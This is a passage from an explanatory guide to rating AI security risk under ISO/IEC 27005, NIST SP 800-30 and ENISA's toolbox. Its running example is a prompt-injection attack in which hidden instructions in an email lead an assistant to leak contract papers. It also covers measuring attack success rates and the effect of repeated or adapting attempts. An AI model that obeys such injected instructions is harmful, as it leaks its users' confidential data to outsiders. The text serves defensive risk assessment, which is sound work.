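| Benefits to record | None from this event | The chatbot also helps people write genuine letters to banks |
| Result | Low on the toolbox's financial criterion | Serious for the victims |

The toolbox's examples of harm to a person would give a higher rating than its financial criterion, which is based on turnover. The example at the low level is wasted time. Losing €2,000 is worse than that for most pensioners, so a moderate or high rating seems more appropriate.

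The chatbot's benefits affect the choice of control. The supplier could make this fraud harder by training its model to refuse every request for a letter about banking. That might look like a clear improvement in a security assessment, but in a societal assessment the supplier would also have to consider people who write poorly and rely on the chatbot to dispute a bank charge.

There is good reason to keep the two assessments separate: security staff can test how easily someone gets past a refusal, but they may know little about pensioners' finances or public trust in banks. The two teams still need to share their findings, since both assessments depend on how often the model fails to refuse. The supplier could list both ratings side by side in one entry. Averaging them would be a mistake, because the result could be "moderate" even when the supplier's loss is trivial and somebody else's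 is disastrous.

The organisational rating can also change when the harm to the victims doesn't. If a court fined the supplier €50 million over the letters, the supplier's loss would be 2.5% of its turnover and the rating would rise from low to high, although the pensioners would be no worse off.

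## How likelihood and impact are combined into risk

To decide which problems to deal with first, an assessor estimates likelihood and impact and combines them into a level of risk. ENISA, NIST and ISO/IEC all describe this step, but they define risk differently, and their methods can produce different ratings from the same facts about the email assistant.

### Four families of definitions

| Risk is | Where the wording appears |
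|---|---|
| The effect of uncertainty on objectives | ISO 31000; ISO/IEC 27000:2018; ISO/IEC 27005:2022; ISO/IEC 23894, which covers AI |
| The potential that threats will exploit vulnerabilities of assets and cause harm | ENISA's online glossary; a note in ISO/IEC 27005:2022 |
| A function of impact and likelihood | NIST SP 800-30; NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; the NIS 2 Directive |
| A combination of the probability of harm and its severity | ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety; the EU AI Act |

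ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024), the European edition of ISO/IEC 27005:2022, takes its definition of risk from ISO 31000 and adds notes. An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, good or bad, so it would include an assistant saving far more time than planned. Other notes narrow this for security, where the effect is usually negative. Uncertainty includes a lack of knowledge about an event, its consequence or its likelihood. This suits learned models, because not knowing how often an assistant obeys hidden instructions is part of the risk. An "effect of uncertainty" is hard to quantify, so ISO/IEC use a separate term, "level of risk", for the significance of a risk in terms of its consequences and their likelihood.

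The wording about threats and vulnerabilities is better for describing a risk than for measuring one. For the email assistant, it describes how an outsider could obtain the contract correspondence by exploiting the model's tendency to follow instructions in emails, but not how likely this is or how much harm it would do.

SP 800-30 defines risk as a measure of how much a potential circumstance or event threatens an entity, and this is "typically a function of" impact and likelihood. NIST does not specify the function because organisations give the two factors different weights. The AI Risk Management Framework combines an event's probability with the magnitude of its consequences. NIS 2 combines the size of a loss or disruption with the likelihood of the incident that causes it.

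Guide 51 defines risk in almost the same words, but its definition comes from product safety, where harm means injury, or damage to property or the environment. A lost contract doesn't clearly count as harm in that sense. The AI Act's definition of risk is also worded similarly, and the Act focuses mainly on people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could therefore rate the email assistant as a serious security risk but find little risk under a definition written for safety.

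The first NIS Directive's definition of risk fits none of the four families because it is closer to a definition of threat. Under its wording, the outsider's email is the risk, so the assessor has nothing to estimate. NIS 2 corrected the definition.

NIST's online glossary gives several definitions of *risk*. Most resemble the one in SP 800-30, but SP 800-160 and a few others use the ISO wording. NISTIR 7435 defines risk as the relative impact of an exploited vulnerability, leaving out likelihood because its definition of threat already covers it. A guide on cryptography defines risk as the highest acceptable probability that a forged message will pass a check.

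The name for the step that combines the estimates also varies. Several of NIST's entries for *risk assessment* give "risk analysis" as a synonym for the whole assessment. In ISO's vocabulary, risk analysis is only the part of the assessment that determines the level of risk, after risk identification and before comparison with the organisation's criteria.

### What a likelihood rating measures

ISO and IEC define likelihood as the "chance of something happening". An assessor may express it in words or numbers and base it on data or judgement. They avoid the word "probability" because English readers tend to take it as a mathematical term.

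NIST divides likelihood into the chance that somebody will start an attack and the chance that the attack, once started, will cause harm. The assessor scores each using evidence, experience and judgement, and the scores are not statistical probabilities. Each score also needs to cover a stated period, such as the next year, because most attacks become likely over a long enough time.

NIST rates the likelihood of accidents by frequency. An error that happens between one and ten times a year has a moderate likelihood, and one that happens more than 100 times a year has a very high likelihood. NIST rates the likelihood of attacks only with phrases such as "highly likely", because past frequency is a poor guide to what an attacker will do next.

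Papadatos and colleagues define likelihood in their toolbox's glossary as ISO does, but the five probability levels in the toolbox mostly describe the state of an organisation's defences:

| Probability level | State of the vulnerabilities and security measures |
|---|---|
| Very high | Exploitable vulnerabilities, with no adequate measures |
| High | Exploitable vulnerabilities, with ineffective or obsolete measures |
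| Moderate | Exploitable vulnerabilities, with measures that could be better |
| Low | Appropriate measures cover all the vulnerabilities |
| Very low | Effective measures cover all the vulnerabilities |

These descriptions don't mention whether anyone wants to attack, so a bakery and a defence contractor with the same assistant and the same measures would get the same level. A company with a language model might also never reach "low", because no known measure fully removes the model's tendency to follow hidden instructions. To claim that level, the company would have to argue that controls around the model, such as an approval step, cover the vulnerability.

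### Rating the email assistant with NIST's tables

Suppose the company has an annual turnover of €20 million and the assistant can still send mail without approval. The assessor considers one threat event over the next year: an outsider uses hidden instructions in email to obtain the contract correspondence. With the sample tables in SP 800-30, the rating could go like this:

1. **Check that the event is relevant.** The scale runs from "possible" to "confirmed". A trusted source has reported this kind of attack, as with EchoLeak, so the event is at least "anticipated".
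2. **Rate the likelihood that somebody tries.** The assessor considers capability, intent and targeting. The attack needs little skill, a rival bidder would gain from the papers, and anyone can write to the company. The rating is high.
3. **Rate the likelihood that an attempt causes harm.** The model ignores many hidden instructions but follows some, and nobody checks the outgoing mail. The assessor chooses moderate.
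4. **Look up the overall likelihood.** High and moderate give moderate.
5. **Rate the impact.** Losing the contract would cost €600,000, or 3% of turnover. The assessor regards this as a major financial loss, which makes the impact high.
6. **Look up the risk.** Moderate likelihood and high impact give a moderate risk.

Step 3 is the hardest to judge. The table shows how the result changes with it if everything else stays the same.

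| Likelihood that an attempt causes harm | Overall likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Low | Low |
| Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| High | High | High |
| Very high | Very high | High |

The company's decision may therefore depend on whether the assessor writes "moderate" or "high" in step 3. A real improvement may also leave the risk level unchanged. If employees have to approve outgoing mail, the assessor might lower the step 3 rating only to "low", because busy people sometimes approve messages without reading them. The risk would still be moderate.

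NIST also provides scores from 0 to 100, which can show such improvements. But "moderate" covers scores from 21 to 79, so two assistants with scores of 25 and 75 would both be rated "moderate". An organisation may set its own boundaries, and probably should for a risk it expects to track over time.

An accident with the same assistant is easier to rate because the assessor can take its frequency from the company's own records, which wasn't possible for the attack. Suppose the assistant has sent papers to the wrong colleague three times in the past year because two people have similar names, which is a moderate frequency. The colleague usually deletes the papers, so the likelihood of harm is low. Combining the moderate frequency with the low likelihood of harm gives a low overall likelihood. With a moderate impact, the risk is low.

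### The event-based and asset-based approaches

ISO/IEC 27005 lets the organisation choose its method. Suppose the company keeps NIST's table for combining likelihood and impact and changes only how it looks for risks, so that the results can be compared.

In the asset-based approach, the assessor identifies the threats to each asset in the inventory and the weaknesses an attacker could exploit. For the rented model, the assessor lists its tendency to follow hidden instructions as a weakness and rates the resulting theft as before, with moderate likelihood, high impact and moderate risk. The mail text kept by the supplier gets a separate row because a thief could steal it without going through the assistant. The system prompt also gets its own row.

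In the event-based approach, the assessor might start with the event "a rival learns our terms before the contract is signed". Working backwards, the assessor finds at least four ways this could happen:

- the assistant forwards the papers
- an employee sends them to the wrong address
- a thief takes the supplier's copy
- the business partner leaks them

The event happens if any one of these four does, so its likelihood is higher than that of a typical row in the asset-based list. If the four were independent and each had a one in four chance over the year, the chance that none happened would be 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 32%, leaving a 68% chance of the event. The assessor might reasonably call this likelihood high, which combined with a high impact gives a high risk.

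The two assessors agree on every fact about the assistant but have rated different things. The event-based result is more useful to directors, who mainly want to know whether they might lose the contract, and the asset-based result to the head of IT, who has to choose a control for each weakness. If the company removes the assistant's permission to send mail, the asset-based rating improves at once, but the event may still be likely because three other routes to it remain open.

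NIST similarly distinguishes assessments that start from threats, from assets and impacts, or from vulnerabilities. It warns that the starting point can bias the results and cause assessors to miss some risks, and recommends using a second starting point as a check. For the email assistant, an event-based assessor might overlook the system prompt, and an asset-based assessor might overlook the business partner.

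### ENISA's common scale

For example, a national authority could use the toolbox to find out how exposed all energy companies are to a new kind of ransomware. Each company assesses the risk with its own method, then converts the result to a common scale from very low to very high.

The toolbox describes each risk scenario by an asset, a threat and a security property. In this scenario, the asset is the contract correspondence and the property is confidentiality. The threat is harder to choose because the catalogue has no entry for prompt injection. "Social engineering" is similar, but it means taking advantage of people's good will. The assessor could use "disclosure of information" or propose a new threat, which the toolbox allows.

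Papadatos and colleagues define risk in their glossary as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, but they calculate it as probability times impact. Their risk levels match this formula if probability and impact are each scored from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). A product of 1 or 2 is a very low risk, 3 or 4 is low, 5 to 9 is moderate, 10 to 16 is high, and 20 or 25 is very high.

For the email assistant, the assessor rates likelihood as moderate (3) and impact as high (4). The product is 12, so the risk is high. NIST's table gives a moderate risk for the same two ratings.

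The next table compares the two methods for every combination of likelihood and impact. Each cell gives NIST's risk level first and the toolbox's second, abbreviated as very low (VL), low (L), moderate (M), high (H) or very high (VH).

| Impact | VL likelihood | L likelihood | M likelihood | H likelihood | VH likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very high** | L / M | M / H | H / H | VH / VH | VH / VH |
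| **High** | L / L | L / M | M / H | H / H | H / VH |
| **Moderate** | VL / L | L / M | M / M | M / H | M / H |
| **Low** | VL / VL | L / L | L / M | L / M | L / H |
| **Very low** | VL / VL | VL / VL | VL / L | VL / L | VL / M |

The toolbox's written list of risk levels omits high impact with moderate probability, the combination that applies to the email assistant, and puts high impact with very high probability under both "high" and "very high". Multiplying impact by probability settles both cases. A worked example in the toolbox also supports the result for the first case, giving a high risk for an impact of 4 out of 5 and a likelihood of 3 out of 5.

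The toolbox gives a higher risk level than NIST's table in 15 of the 25 combinations of likelihood and impact, and never a lower one. Unlike the toolbox, NIST's table never rates a risk above its impact level, however likely the event is. For example, if the assistant's misleading summaries waste ten minutes of somebody's time almost every day, the impact is low and the likelihood is very high. The risk is low in NIST's table and high in the toolbox.

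Neither answer is wrong. NIST's table focuses on events that could do serious damage, while the toolbox also covers the small, constant harms that are common with learned models. But the toolbox's answer may be too high for a few wasted minutes, because it multiplies the numbers assigned to two levels, not an actual probability and loss. ENISA's financial scale numbers a very low impact 1 and a high impact 4, but the upper limit for a high impact is 500 times that for a very low one.

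The company's results so far are:

| Method | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's tables | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| ISO/IEC 27005, asset-based, with NIST's table | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| ISO/IEC 27005, event-based, with NIST's table | High | High | High |
| Toolbox, with the company's likelihood from NIST's tables | Moderate | High | High |
| Toolbox, with its own probability levels | High | High | High |

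In the last row, the assessor counted the model's training as a security measure that exists but isn't effective enough. An assessor who thinks there is no adequate measure at all would choose a very high probability, and the risk would also be very high.

The authority therefore ends up with "moderate" if the company reports its final NIST rating under the same name, but "high" if the company reports the likelihood and impact and lets the authority combine them. Papadatos and colleagues supply conversions for four methods used in Europe, but SP 800-30 is not among them. They also show that levels with the same name are not always equivalent. Monarc, a method with only three risk levels, rates the worst possible case "high", which the toolbox converts to "very high". A company that uses NIST's tables should report the likelihood and impact along with the final rating.

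### Why likelihood is hard to set for a learned model

For the payroll server's missing update, an assessor can look up whether criminals are exploiting the flaw and check whether the server has the faulty version. An exploit that worked on one server will probably work much the same way on another. For the email assistant, there may be no record of past attacks, and the same message may work one day and fail the next.

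NIST says that the likelihood of an attack by skilled attackers can be very uncertain, and describes two extreme ways to handle this. An organisation can assume that the attack is certain to happen in the foreseeable future, or that an event nobody has observed is unlikely. For the email assistant, the first assumption leads to a high risk if the assessor also assumes that the attack will work, while the second leads to a low risk. The risk rating would therefore depend more on the choice of assumption than on anything the company knows about its assistant.

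The company can get better evidence by attacking its own assistant. The attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which an attack achieves its goal. If the company sends 200 test messages with hidden instructions and the assistant obeys 20, the rate is 10%. This helps only with step 3 of the rating, because the company made the attempts itself and the rate doesn't indicate whether an outsider will try.

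US government researchers have worked on this kind of test for what they call agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which somebody puts instructions into data that an AI agent will read. The US AI Safety Institute, now NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), adapted its *AgentDojo-Inspect* software from a test environment created at the Swiss university ETH Zurich for research on hijacking and defences against it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes its efforts to improve the tests.

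In a later post about hijacking, NIST reported that CAISI had found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek more vulnerable than leading US models. Two companies with otherwise identical assistants and permissions could therefore need different ratings in step 3 because they rent different models.

A success rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers use. If they copy old examples from the internet, the supplier may have trained the model to resist exactly those, and the measured rate could be too low for a serious attacker, who would try something new.

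If the assistant ignores all 200 messages, the attacks' true success rate could still be about 1.5%, since a model with that rate would pass all 200 tests about 5% of the time. This calculation also treats the messages as a random sample of real attacks, which they are not.

### What repeated attempts do to the estimate

An email costs almost nothing, so an attacker who fails once can easily try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the others, the chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − *p*. The chance that all of *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

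1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 25, this is 1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup>, or about 93%.

| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success if *p* = 10% | Chance of at least one success if *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 25 | 93% | 22% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |

An attacker with a 10% success rate per attempt needs seven attempts for a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Reducing the rate to 1% helps a lot against an attacker who sends a few emails, but much less against one who sends hundreds.

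The assessor therefore has to decide whether the threat event is one email or a year of emails from the same attacker. Suppose the company sets its own boundaries so that a 10% chance of harm is low and a 93% chance is high. For one email, step 3 is low and the risk is moderate. For 25 emails, both are high. To choose between these ratings, the assessor needs the number of attempts as well as the success rate.

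The leak also needs to happen only once, because refusing later requests won't get the contract papers back from the outsider. For a harm that the company can easily reverse, such as a wrong label on one message, the average number of successful attempts might be a better measure than the chance of at least one.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula can give a figure that is much too high or much too low. The figure is too high if the attacker keeps repeating something that can't work. Suppose the company's 10% success rate is an average over many kinds of message, and the attacker chooses one kind and sends it 25 times. The table shows three ways that average could arise.

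| How the 10% average arises | Chance of success after 25 attempts with one kind of message |
|---|---|
| Every kind works 10% of the time | 93% |
| Half the kinds work 20% of the time, and the rest never work | 50% |
| One kind in ten always works, and the rest never work | 10% |

Sending each message only once can't distinguish these cases. The company would have to send several messages repeatedly and record how often each one works. That takes more effort, but it shows whether persistence alone helps an attacker.

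An attacker who learns from failures can succeed much more often than the formula predicts. If the first attempt has a 2% chance of success and each new version adds two percentage points, ten attempts have about a 69% chance of at least one success, compared with 18% if the chance stays at 2%. The outsider may learn something even without access to the company's systems, for example if the assistant's automatic replies show how it interpreted the message.

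NIST uses the term threat shifting for changes attackers make in response to defences. Attackers can change the timing, the target, the resources they use or the method. An outsider who can't get past the email assistant might wait until the company is close to signing the contract, write to a less careful department, use an AI system to generate thousands of variants, or move the instruction from the email into an attachment. Once the attacker changes the method, the success rate the company measured on the old one no longer applies.

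The value of *n* also depends on how quickly the company notices the attempts and how easily the attacker can return under another name. If the company logs the assistant's refused requests, it may notice the third attempt and block the sender before the twenty-fifth. But the attacker could send each message from a new address.

For these reasons, the formula is better for comparing assumptions than for predicting an attack. The company could calculate the risk for one, ten and 50 attempts, and state which of these it expects its monitoring to allow. It could then record the risk as "moderate to high" and note what would show which level applies, such as a test with new attacks. NIST allows such ranges, and a range is more accurate here than a single level based on a guess.

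### One weakness in many products

A rating of the email assistant covers only that system. Suppose the company also uses the same rented model for its customer chatbot and its fraud checks, and each of the three systems has a 10% chance per year of a successful attack that would cost €600,000. The company rates each system separately and treats 10% as a low likelihood. Combined with the high impact, this makes each risk low in NIST's table and moderate in the toolbox.

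The total depends on whether the attacks succeed together:

| | Three unrelated weaknesses | One shared weakness that always affects all three |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | €180,000 | €180,000 |
| Chance of at least one successful attack | 27% | 10% |
| Chance of all three in the same year | 0.1% | 10% |
| Loss if all three succeed | €1.8 million | €1.8 million |

A shared weakness leaves the average loss unchanged and reduces the chance that anything goes wrong, but it makes the worst case 100 times as likely. A loss of €1.8 million is 9% of the company's turnover, which is a very high impact on ENISA's scale. If the company rated the three systems together, the risk would rise to moderate in NIST's table and high in the toolbox.

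Real systems probably fall between the two columns. A hidden instruction that works on the email assistant may fail on the chatbot, which has a different system prompt and fewer permissions. The company can also make the worst case less likely by using a different model for the fraud checks, although the two models may still share some weaknesses.

Systems without AI can also have connected risks. SP 800-30 lists, among other accidents, a series of disk errors in devices that an organisation bought at the same time from the same supplier. According to NIST, the worst-case impact normally sets an upper limit on a single risk, but this limit may not hold if several risks materialise at once or the same one materialises repeatedly. NIST advises organisations to look for such connections when they combine the risks of several systems.

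A language model can create the same connection between unrelated companies. If an outsider finds an instruction that works against a popular model, thousands of assistants may be vulnerable to it at once. Each customer may have correctly rated its own risk as moderate, but none can see the total risk across all customers. The supplier knows how many customers use the model but may not know what permissions they have given it.

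A national authority could collect the ratings through ENISA's toolbox, but it could not tell from 500 reports of "moderate" that all 500 companies rent the same model. The toolbox already has a place to list the assets involved in each risk scenario. If companies recorded the model's name and version there, the authority could at least count how many of them depend on it.
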